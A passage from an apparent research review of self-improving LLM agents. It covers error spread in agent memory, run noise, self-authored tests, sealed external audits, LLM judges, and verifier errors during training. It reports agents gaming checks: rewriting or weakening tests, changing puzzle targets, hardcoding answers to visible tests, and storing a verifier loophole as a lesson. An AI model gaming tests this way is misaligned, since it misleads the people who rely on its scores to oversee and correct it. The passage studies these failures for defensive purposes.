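An average over many runs can hide opposite outcomes. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions from a store of its earlier answers and adds each new answer to the store. The agent never deletes records, so true ones can dilute false ones but can't replace them. All 220 runs started with 90% of the records false. By the end, the records were mostly false in 173 runs, mostly true in 39, and somewhere in between in the other 8.

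Stored errors can fade or multiply, depending on how often the agent copies them. Suppose an agent reads five records chosen at random before each answer, and a small share $s$ of all records is false. It will see a false record on a share of about $5s$ of its tasks. If it copies the false record with probability $\gamma$, the share of new records that are false is about $5s\gamma$. This is larger than $s$ when $\gamma$ is above one in five, so the false share grows above that rate and shrinks below it.

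Chen and colleagues use the same threshold, one divided by the number of records read. By comparing a model's measured copying rate with this threshold, they correctly predicted the direction of change in 353 of 360 runs with real facts. The models also copied false records more readily when they read more of them at once. As a result, a mostly false store produces further false answers, while the share of false records in a mostly true store gradually falls.

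The proportions depend heavily on how the agent searches its memory. Ranking records by similarity, as most agents do, changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points. The experiment also began with many false records, a much harsher test than one wrong lesson in a large memory. But its finding that false records can become diluted in one run and multiply in another from the same starting conditions still applies, so a figure like the 45% predicted for BIRD may not describe any particular run.

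### Noise and task order

An agent's performance can fall during a run because the tasks get harder or by chance, even if its memory contains no errors. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software repairs and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, which is at least as large as many of the reported effects of memory.

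Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, examined how chance and task order affect agents that learn. In the main experiments, they used GPT-5-mini to test ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores short procedures from successful attempts. They gave the lesson writers the benchmark's own verdict on each attempt so that a faulty judge would not distort the results.

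In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with a memory than without one. One would expect this if small early differences lead to different memories, which then lead to different choices. But the evidence was weaker for two other models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ReasoningBank increased the variation in only 5 of 12 cases.

Task order had a clearer effect. WebArena's standard order starts with easier tasks in several parts of the benchmark. In some of them, an agent without memory passes about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of the later ones. A chart of its success over time would look like steadily accumulating damage, even though the agent stores nothing. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in two random orders, with three runs of each:

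| WebArena success rate | Standard order | First random order | Second random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

Without memory, the agent solved 54.8% of tasks. ReasoningBank's small gain in the standard order could be due to chance, even after Ye and colleagues increased the runs to six. In random order, both memories made the agent worse. But on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in both random orders.

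Stored errors could explain the losses on WebArena. An agent that meets hard tasks early has more failures to draw lessons from, and it keeps those lessons for the rest of the run. Ye and colleagues found many lessons that recommended using a site's programming interface, although the agent could only use a browser. When they gave the lesson writer more information about the tasks and the environment, success in the first random order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, which was still lower than with no memory.

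None of this shows that the errors multiplied, because a memory that distracts the agent equally on every task would also lower the average. Evidence that they multiplied would be a gap between the agents with and without memory that widens during the run, along with a growing number of wrong lessons derived from earlier ones.

### A loophole that entered memory on its own

Ye and colleagues also found a lesson that came from a real verifier loophole. One task asked whether a person could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map website didn't produce a route, so the agent took the two places' coordinates from the web address and used the haversine formula to calculate the straight-line distance between them. It then multiplied that distance by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road and guessed the driving time. The verifier checked only that the answer contained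 "yes", so the attempt passed.

The agent stored a lesson that called this method a "robust routing fallback". The agent had answered the original question correctly, but the method could easily give a wrong estimate for a journey across a river or through heavy traffic. Later in the run, the agent retrieved the lesson and used the method again. In runs where the lesson appeared earlier, it also appeared more often afterwards.

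Here a loophole led to a pass, then to a stored lesson, and then to later behaviour, without anyone planting it. The case is less convincing as evidence of growth, because a lesson stored on the tenth task has more opportunities for reuse than one stored on the eightieth, even if the agent retrieves both at the same rate. To show that the method was spreading, researchers would have to count how often the agent used it per map task and how many new lessons recommended it.

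A chance failure can also produce a lesson that affects later choices. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave an agent a choice between two tools, one with a clearly better record over hundreds of runs. After the better tool failed once by chance, a model wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's instructions. Another session of the same model then read the lesson alongside the full record of both tools. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

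A lucky success for the worse tool had almost no comparable effect. The full record outweighed one misleading pass, which supports the idea that later evidence can dilute an error. But the agent in Nakayashiki's experiment could see reliable statistics, while an exploit produces misleading evidence every time it passes.

### What would show that errors multiply?

A falling score is compatible with several explanations, and each calls for a different control:

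| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The later tasks are harder | An agent without memory, on the same tasks in the same order |
| The run was unlucky | Many complete runs in several random orders |
| The agent would have made the mistake anyway | The same memory with the wrong lesson corrected or removed |
| One old lesson keeps causing the same damage | A copy of the memory that the agent can read but can't add to |
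| The grader changed or shares the agent's errors | A measure of true performance that the agent can't influence |

Some studies already include parts of this design. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compares an agent that stores its own driving plans with one whose memories are similar but contain only correct plans. The agent that stored its own plans did worse from the start, so the gap shows that stored errors matter but not that they multiply. *StateWise* (2026) compares a correct record, a corrupted version and no record at all under otherwise identical conditions. Removing the corrupted record reduced unsafe actions but barely helped the agent complete its tasks, because the agent still lacked the correct information. Researchers who only delete an error might therefore mistake the effect of missing information for lasting damage from the error.

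Chen and colleagues found that runs of different models tended to have similar outcomes when they shared a random seed, which fixed the chance elements of a run. Five such runs gave about as much information as 1.33 independent ones. Thousands of tasks within a single run can likewise provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks, because they all depend on one memory and the chance events that shaped it early on.

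A direct test would start many copies of an agent with identical memories and plant one wrong lesson in half of them. In each half, some copies could write new lessons, while the rest could only read the old ones. All the copies would work through the same tasks. Researchers would then use lineage records and an independent check to count new wrong lessons of the same kind. The difference in counts between copies with and without the planted lesson would give an estimate of $m$ for that error. Repeating the test with different verifiers would show whether a loophole can push $m$ above 1 when an ordinary mistake would die out.

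## Can an agent judge its own improvements?

An agent that rewrites its own skills or code needs a gate, a test that each new version must pass before it replaces the current one. How much the gate can be trusted depends on who controls it and what information it uses. Three arrangements are common, and each fails in a different way.

With a fixed test, the agent can change only its program. The test may still have a loophole, like the harness that passed half-finished kernels, and the agent may find it during a long search. But a developer who notices the loophole can close it, and scores from the first and tenth rounds are comparable.

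A judge model without a reference answer can compare the agent's work only with what the judge already knows. Its errors therefore depend on the subject, and no single fix removes them.

When an agent revises its own tests along with its program, a rising score may mean that the program has improved or that the tests have become easier. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the program and the tests can both contain the same misunderstanding.

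### Full marks and no points

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied self-written tests by having seven language models write programs that play Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a first set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the program, the tests and their results, and could then rewrite both the program and the tests. The researchers measured true performance by running the final program through 30 complete games hidden from the model.

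On Pong, GPT-5.5 finished with a self-score of 1.00, the highest possible. The program's true score was -21.0, which is the minimum because a game ends when one side reaches 21 points. The program had lost every point of every game. Random play does slightly better at -20.7, winning about one point every three games, and the human reference score is 14.6.

The other models did little better at judging themselves. Across seven models and five games, all 35 final programs had a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of them played worse than random.

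A self-score and a game score can differ so much partly because they measure different things. The self-score is usually the share of the agent's tests that pass. A test might check, for example, that the paddle moves up when the ball is above it. A program can pass that test and still move the paddle too late to hit the ball.

In some runs the agent never found a good program, and in others it found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Nearly all of its tests passed throughout, so the agent couldn't tell from what it could see which version to keep.

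Only part of the gap comes from the agent writing its own tests. The hidden games also included conditions the agent couldn't observe, such as "sticky" controls that sometimes repeat the previous move. An outside programmer who didn't know about these controls might have written equally misleading tests.

### A limit on judging from the inside

Guo and colleagues tested two obvious safeguards on Breakout with six models: forbidding the agent from weakening its tests, and requiring tests that a trivial program would fail. For four of the six models, each safeguard left the final program worse on average than no safeguard. Under the first, an agent can still make its tests stricter without making them more relevant. Under the second, a program can still beat a trivial one while being worse than the previous round's program.

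They also prove a limit that applies to any gate relying only on evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the gate rejects a change that does no harm, and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of the visible evidence after harmless and harmful changes. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ \ge\ 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases, and 1 if the evidence always reveals which case it is.

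The proof treats the gate's acceptance as an event, which has probability $1-\alpha$ after a harmless change and $\beta$ after a harmful one. The difference, $1-\alpha-\beta$, can't be larger than the distance, and rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose the distance is 0.2. The agent's tests might pass after 95% of harmless changes and 75% of harmful ones, with nothing else in the log to distinguish the two. A gate that accepts every change that passes then rejects 5% of the harmless changes and accepts 75% of the harmful ones. These error rates add up to 80%, the lowest total the bound allows. A different gate can lower one rate by raising the other, but at least one of them must be 40% or higher. If the gate rejects only 10% of the harmless changes, it accepts at least 70% of the harmful ones.

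A cleverer gate can't get around this, because the missing information isn't in the evidence. The agent needs better evidence, which can come from outside or from testing its program under more realistic conditions. The bound identifies when self-judgment must fail, but not how often it does, because it doesn't show that the distance is usually small.

### The sealed audit

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is called SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its own tests and can use them for debugging, but they no longer decide whether a new version takes effect. Instead, the system runs the current program and the proposed one through a small set of hidden games, separate from those used to measure true performance. If $b$ is the current program's average score and $c$ the new one's, the system accepts the change when

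$$c \ \ge\ b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

The last term allows for noise, with $\rho$ as a relative margin and $\delta_{\min}$ as a minimum one.

The audit has to meet four conditions. The system must choose the hidden games, since the agent might choose easy ones. The agent must not see the games or the scores, or it could tailor its program to them. It must learn only whether the system accepted the change, because a numerical score would give it something new to optimise. After a rejection, the program and the tests must return to their last accepted state, so a bad version can't become the starting point for the next round.

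The table gives the final Breakout scores for two of the six models. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. The number after each ± is half the distance between the best and worst of three runs.

| What decides whether a new version is kept | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; every version is kept | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.9 ± 0.8 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 8.4 ± 1.4 |
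| The new version must beat a trivial program | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 8.1 ± 1.4 |
| The agent's own tests, with a return to the old version | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 13.4 ± 5.8 |
| Sealed audit | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 30.0 ± 9.7 |
| The same audit, with its scores shown to the agent | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |

The audit raised the average score for all six models. GPT-5.5's average rose from 7.4 to 15.2, but its runs varied widely. The reported averages and spreads imply that its best run without the audit scored at least 10.0 and its worst run with the audit scored no more than about 10.1, so the two groups almost certainly overlap. Gemini's result is much firmer, because the same arithmetic puts its worst run with the audit at 17 or higher and its best run without it at 9 or lower.

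The evidence is less clear about how much of the gain comes from the audit being external. In a smaller Breakout experiment with four models, Guo and colleagues gave every arrangement the same number of proposed programs. The average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the sealed audit. Keeping an old version to fall back on therefore produced about four fifths of the improvement, even though the agent was grading itself. In the main experiment, where the number of proposals wasn't equal, the same four models got only about a quarter of the improvement with the self-graded gate.

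The audit can also be wrong, because it uses only a sample of games. In one run, a new program replaced a better one because it raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, even though true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later proposals, which kept the agent from getting worse but also from recovering the better program.

The margin for noise also lets small declines accumulate. With $\rho$ at 10%, an arbitrary figure, each accepted version could score 10% lower than the one before, and ten such steps would leave about 35% of the original score. Comparing each proposal with the best version so far, as well as the current one, would prevent this.

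A gate also does not supply ideas. On Pong, the audit raised GPT-5.5's score from -21 to -6, but two weaker models stayed at -21 because they never proposed anything worth protecting. Across three games other than Breakout, the audit improved 9 of 12 results, left two unchanged and slightly lowered one.

### A judge that has to solve the problem first

Atari games keep score automatically, so building an outside audit is easy. Many tasks have no such score, so developers use a language model as judge. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from the hypothesis that a judge with no reference answer works out its own answer, then approves the agent's answer if the two agree.

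Let $c$ be the chance that the judge's own answer is right (its competence), and let $k$ be the number of possible answers. The judge approves a right answer with probability $c$. It approves a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake itself, which has probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$ if its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

On questions with four options, a judge that is right 70% of the time approves 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A judge that guesses is right 25% of the time and approves 25% of each, so its verdict contains no information about whether an answer is right.

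Chen and colleagues summarise this as the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

The result is above one half, the value for guessing, only if $c$ is greater than $1/k$. Even then, the judge's approval may be uninformative, because the judge and the agent may tend to choose the same wrong answers. The same lack of independence between errors undermined second opinions on stored scores. If a judge is right 40% of the time but also agrees with 40% of the agent's wrong answers, its approval is again no evidence that the agent is right.

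Claude Sonnet served as the main judge. The researchers measured its competence by having it answer the questions without seeing anyone else's attempt:

| Questions | Judge's own accuracy | Highest AUC predicted | AUC measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free answers | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, four options | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

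The judge couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the mathematics questions, where guessing would score 20%. Four judges from other companies also did poorly on mathematics and better on the factual questions.

Comparing answers to different questions can hide this weakness. On the factual questions, the AUC was 0.86 when the researchers compared right and wrong answers to different questions, but 0.74 when they compared answers to the same question. Right answers come mostly from easy questions, so a judge can raise its AUC in the first comparison by scoring all answers to easy questions highly. The science figure could only be measured that way, so it is optimistic. This may be why Claude Haiku, a smaller judge, exceeded its predicted maximum on the science questions. Seeing the agent's reasoning may also have helped Haiku with questions it couldn't answer alone.

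Published benchmark scores can overstate competence too. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84.0% counting only those it finished, and 62.6% counting unfinished ones as unsolved. On similar questions that were less likely to be in its training data, it scored 54.7%. A developer who relied on the 84.0% figure would expect Sonnet to be a much better judge than it is.

### When checking is easier than solving

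The hypothesis doesn't apply to every kind of judging. Someone who can't derive a formula may still notice that its units are wrong, and a judge that can run a kernel on fresh memory doesn't need to know how to write one. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to questions with a single right answer, judged without outside evidence.

A judge is much more accurate when it has evidence to check answers against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither a reference answer nor background material had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers) of 64.5%. Relevant background raised it to 85.2%, and a reference answer to 91.9%. The reference helps partly because a right answer repeats it, so the judge can simply compare the two. But on summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a reference led the judge to mark correct sentences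 as errors.

An easier way to get an answer to compare with the agent's is to have the judge answer the question before it sees the agent's attempt. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this makes a judge better at spotting wrong answers when its own answer is right. When its own answer is wrong, the judge does worse because it marks down correct attempts that disagree with it.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment that let a judge decide which revisions of a skill an agent kept. On the factual questions, a judge that had told right from wrong answers better than chance accepted none of the harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the useful ones. A judge that had failed this test accepted a third of the harmful revisions. On mathematics, the agent scored 23.8% with a judge that had failed the test, compared with 35.0% when revisions were chosen at random.

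Passing the test didn't produce a better agent, though. With the more competent judge, the agent finished at 82.5% on the factual questions, compared with 87.5% for random choice and 90.8% for a verifier that knew the answers. There were only two or three runs of each kind, and the judge's range overlapped with that of random choice. A judge that rejects too much keeps the agent from improving as well as from getting worse.

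### A gate stuck on one score

Some judges have enough knowledge but still fail because their verdicts don't depend on the property they are supposed to assess. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, audited a gate on their company's platform for automatically improving customers' agents. Before the platform trains a model on an agent's past work, a language model scores the variety of the training examples from 0 to 1. Its instructions are to reward examples drawn from many tasks and to lower the score if a few tasks supply most of them.

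Wang and Qi varied the share of the data that came from the most common task and recorded ten scores at each level. In the setting used in production, the score was 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether that task supplied a third of the examples or more than four fifths. It stayed the same when they deleted every mention of imbalance from the prompt. No error message appeared, and the platform's staff had assumed the gate worked because it always returned a number.

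In 9 of the 37 configurations tested, the score stayed the same at all four levels of imbalance. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, the one in production. But 33 of the 37 configurations used that model, so the count alone doesn't show that the model was the cause. When all three models received identical inputs, only the two larger ones changed their scores in response to the imbalance.

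The failure also depended on the number of tasks. With examples from six tasks rather than three, the same small model lowered its score from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew, instead of keeping it constant. A developer who had tested the gate only on six tasks would have thought it worked.

A simple check would have caught the problem. Wang and Qi recommend deleting the property that a gate is meant to judge and confirming that the score changes, which took them 40 calls to the model. They also recommend testing that technical settings take effect. In their case, a company server had been silently dropping the required output format from each request. The gate started working after they replaced the general instruction with a rule that capped the score at 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples.

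A gate that does respond may still be weak, so Wang and Qi define verifier strength as the Matthews correlation between a verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a verifier that always gives the same verdict. Simple accuracy doesn't work as a measure of strength because, if 90% of an agent's changes are good, a verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judge models, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) likewise found that raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate.

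For example, a language model judged 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks that a program had also checked. It correctly passed 30 and correctly failed 38, but it also passed 4 failures and failed 8 successes. Its strength was

$$\sigma = \frac{30 \times 38 - 4 \times 8}{\sqrt{34 \times 38 \times 42 \times 46}} \approx 0.70$$

where the numbers under the root are the attempts the judge passed, the real successes, the real failures and the attempts the judge failed.

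All four wrong passes came from repeated attempts at one task. A loophole would produce this pattern, but the repetition also means that the 80 attempts provide much less evidence than 80 independent ones would. When Wang and Qi allowed for the repetition, the plausible range for the judge's strength ran from 0.36 to 1.00. The estimate also applies to only one model with one prompt. The judge needs a new measurement if either changes, and before it controls which lessons to retire.

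### Letting the test improve as well

A fixed test becomes less useful as an agent gets better. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge account of research there, compares a test to a ceiling because progress slows or stops once the agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. The researchers address this by letting the evaluator develop together with the agent.

That brings back the danger seen in the Atari games. *DecoEvo*, which develops an agent's skills alongside the rubric for grading them, warns that if rubrics are chosen by the agent's own score, the score can rise because the rubric got easier. *Regimes* (2026) holds that an improvement loop shouldn't be able to rewrite its measuring instrument at all.

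*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to change the metric without giving the agent control of it. The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw. A search tries different combinations and favours those whose verdicts match a reference set of only ten trusted examples. It also uses the consensus among verdicts on unlabelled outputs. A second trusted set, which the search never reads, provides a check on the result.

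The agent then used this metric to improve its skills. On programming exercises, database queries and written reports, its gains were 88% to 110% of those the same method achieved with the true answers, or with the best available rubric where no true answers existed. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards around the trusted examples, the metric degenerated and no longer detected anything useful.

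A small amount of outside information can help a lot, but the reference set has to supply what the agent lacks. Its verdicts must come from outside the agent, or the metric will learn to reproduce the agent's mistakes. It also needs bad examples as well as good ones, because a metric that approves everything would agree perfectly with a set of ten good outputs.

The set also has to include examples of the loophole, and random sampling can miss them. If an exploit appears in 5% of an agent's outputs, a random sample of ten will miss it about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). To cover the half-finished kernel, someone who already knew about the exploit would have to add such a kernel deliberately and label it incorrect, even though the harness passed it.

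Catching new exploits therefore still requires a separate check. In the report-writing task, the agent developed skills that gamed the rubric. An independent judge flagged this, and adding one detector fixed the problem. Afterwards, a judge given the reports' purpose preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the comparisons where it reached a decision.

### Right about agents, wrong about changes

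Developers often validate a verifier by checking that it ranks a broad collection of agents correctly. But a gate usually has to compare the current version of an agent with a slightly altered copy, rather than a very good agent with a very bad one.

*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines improvement fidelity as a verifier's reliability on those comparisons. $\Delta_V$ is the change in the verifier's score when a new version replaces the old one, and $\Delta_*$ is the real change in performance once the new version is in use. Fidelity requires the two to have the same sign and to rank competing proposals in the same order.

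A verifier can rank agents almost perfectly overall and still approve changes that make an agent worse. Suppose it ranks ten agents correctly by true performance, except that it swaps the sixth and seventh. The correlation between its ranking and the true one is about 0.99, but whenever the improvement process proposes replacing the better of those two agents with the worse one, the verifier approves.

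In this example the damage is small, because neighbouring agents differ little. Wang and colleagues also show that if a verifier's score is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ for any agent, it correctly shows whether a change helps or hurts whenever the real effect is larger than $2\varepsilon$. A bound on the average error doesn't guarantee this. A verifier that is accurate almost everywhere can be badly wrong about one kind of program, and a search that favours high scores will tend to end up with programs of that kind.

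Language models used as judges show a similar gap between overall and local accuracy. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 requests. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Picking the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the possible gain over picking at random. Ties caused much of this shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 different scores. In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking the judge which was better raised the share from 21% to 61%.

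A verifier that compares two versions correctly today can still be wrong about what happens once other people or agents react to the change. Wang and colleagues examined 90 decisions in two simplified poker games and a simulated social game. In 51 of them, none of the verifier's top-rated options was among those that worked best in use. In one of the poker games, 2.5% of apparent improvements proved harmful when opponents had one step to adapt, compared with 51.7% when they had eight.

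Testing every proposal under realistic conditions would solve this but often takes too many resources. Wang and colleagues reserve the realistic tests for proposals where the result is most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulator, where they could test four of eight proposals, the average loss from choosing the wrong one was 0.0055 with this method and 0.0435 when the four were picked at random. The method made almost no difference in one poker game, and results in the social game varied too much to tell whether it helped.

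## What happens when passing solutions are trained into the model?

A gate determines whether a new version of an agent takes effect. In expert iteration, the verifier has a larger role because the model is trained on the solutions that pass.

Some simple arithmetic shows which wrong solutions survive repeated filtering. Suppose that 50% of a model's solutions are correct, 48% contain ordinary errors and 2% are exploits. The verifier passes 90% of the correct solutions, 10% of the ordinary errors and all of the exploits. Suppose also that each round of expert iteration gives a model that produces the three kinds in exactly the proportions of its training data. If kind $k$ starts with share $x_k$ and passes at rate $v_k$, its share after $n$ rounds is

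$$\text{share}_k(n) = \frac{x_k\, v_k^{\,n}}{\sum_j x_j\, v_j^{\,n}}$$

All the numbers here are invented for illustration:

| Rounds of training | Correct | Ordinary errors | Exploits | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 51.8% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 89.7% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 91.0% |

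An ordinary error passes the verifier only by chance, and the probability of it passing three rounds in a row is one in a thousand. A solution that exploits a loophole in the verifier passes every time, so it remains after filtering has removed the random errors.

The ratio of exploits to correct solutions also rises slowly, because this verifier rejects a tenth of the correct solutions. After the third round, true performance starts to fall while the pass rate keeps rising. If the verifier passed every correct solution, the ratio would stay at one exploit for every 25 correct solutions.

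The result is worse for hard tasks, as it was in the calculation of how many passes are wrong. If the model starts with 5% correct solutions, 94% ordinary errors and 1% exploits, about 21% of its solutions are exploits after three rounds.

The calculation rests on strong assumptions. Real models don't copy the mix of solutions they were trained on. They may pick up a habit from a few examples or ignore those examples, and a rare exploit can disappear by chance. The calculation shows how filtering changes the training data, but we would need an experiment to find out what a model learns from that data.

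### A puzzle in which the model can edit the test

Such an experiment needs a task where researchers can measure true performance exactly. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built one from an arithmetic puzzle in *Countdown-Code*. The model receives two files. One contains a few numbers, a target and a blank for an expression that reaches the target using each number once. The other contains the test. Because the model returns both files, it can change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything instead of solving the puzzle.

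The test reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The researchers separately calculate a true reward by checking the expression against the original numbers and target, but they don't use it in training. An attempt that earns the test reward without the true one counts as an exploit.

For training data, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were exploits in which o4-mini had tampered with the test, unprompted, when it couldn't find an answer.

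The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. When eight small open models went straight into this stage, two learned to exploit the test, while the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then trained those six on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning.

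*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, reports that two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began exploiting the test within 100 steps. Exploits peaked at 80% to 90% of their attempts during training, and their true performance collapsed. The other four models exploited the test little or not at all, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero throughout.

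Neither outcome resembles the gradual change in the table. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem. When a model can't solve a puzzle, an exploit may be the only attempt that passes, so it gets all the credit. But if a model never tries the exploit, training can't reinforce it, which may be why four of the models were barely affected.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also have learned a particular trick from the examples. After training on o4-mini's solutions, it almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to exploit without any examples, always changed the target instead. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and replaced the 57 with 175. These are different models, though, so the examples might not explain the whole difference.

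Llama-3.2-3B exploited the test in fewer than 20% of attempts after training on the original examples. Khalifa and colleagues then made smaller sets of 2,000 examples, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. With each of these sets, the model eventually exploited the test in about 80% of attempts. The 5% set contained only 100 exploits, fewer than the original set, which suggests that the proportion of exploits matters more than their number. Two other small models exploited the test less with the 5% set than with the 10% and 20% sets.

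Exploiting tests carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, the Python exercises used in the Reflexion experiments, the researchers showed the models only some of the tests. Among programs that passed these visible tests, a judge model flagged exploits in 3% of those from the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% of those from the model after both stages of training. The exploit was usually different this time, with the model writing in fixed answers to the visible tests and leaving the test code alone. The judge's agreement with human labels was only moderate in some cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is large.

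### When a false positive is worth learning

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Suppose first that the errors are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the verifier's false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct solution. With $r^* = 1$ for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

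$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

The first term is the same for every attempt, so it cancels when training compares each attempt's reward with the average. This leaves the true reward multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. In the invented example, leaving out the exploits, $J$ is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. The training signal is weaker but still favours correct solutions.

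Some models can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were accurate. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

Errors that the model can trigger behave differently. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used an accurate verifier, except that it also passed any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi give these results:

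| What the verifier wrongly passed | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and then mostly reasoned as before. Once nearly every attempt passed, no attempt scored above the average, so the model had nothing left to learn from training and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model began writing code that it couldn't run and making up the output. This produced wrong answers, but training reinforced the habit along with the word.

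Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. They score each attempt with an accurate verifier, subtract the average for that problem and divide by the standard deviation, which gives the attempt's advantage. If $m$ attempts contain the trigger $t$, and their advantages are $A_1$ to $A_m$, the conditional advantage is their average:

$$C(t) = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_m}{m}$$

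A positive value means that attempts with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers repeated the experiment using many short sequences of words and symbols as triggers. Common triggers led to collapse if their value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a positive value could spread along with the correct reasoning around them, while rare ones with a negative value tended to disappear before the model learned to use them.

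The model never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. If the exploits in the first table passed only half the time, filtering would also reduce their share, from 2% to about 0.7% in three rounds, because correct solutions would pass more often.

A low error rate before training is therefore little reassurance. In another version of the experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and accuracy reached a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues limited the accepted wrong answers to one side, the verifier passed fewer of them at the start, but the models ended up worse. The one-sided error probably taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

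Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### A leaky test suite that did little damage

In these experiments, researchers chose the trigger or gave the model access to the test. Ordinary test suites also pass wrong programs, but usually because they have too few tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of training a model on such a suite. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, including how large a difference would count as harm.

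The tasks came from MBPP, the other set of Python exercises in the Reflexion experiments. Each task has about three original tests, and a later project added about 105 more to each. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. Everything else was the same, with five runs in each group and 400 training steps per run. Zhang then used the added tests to score both groups on tasks they hadn't trained on.

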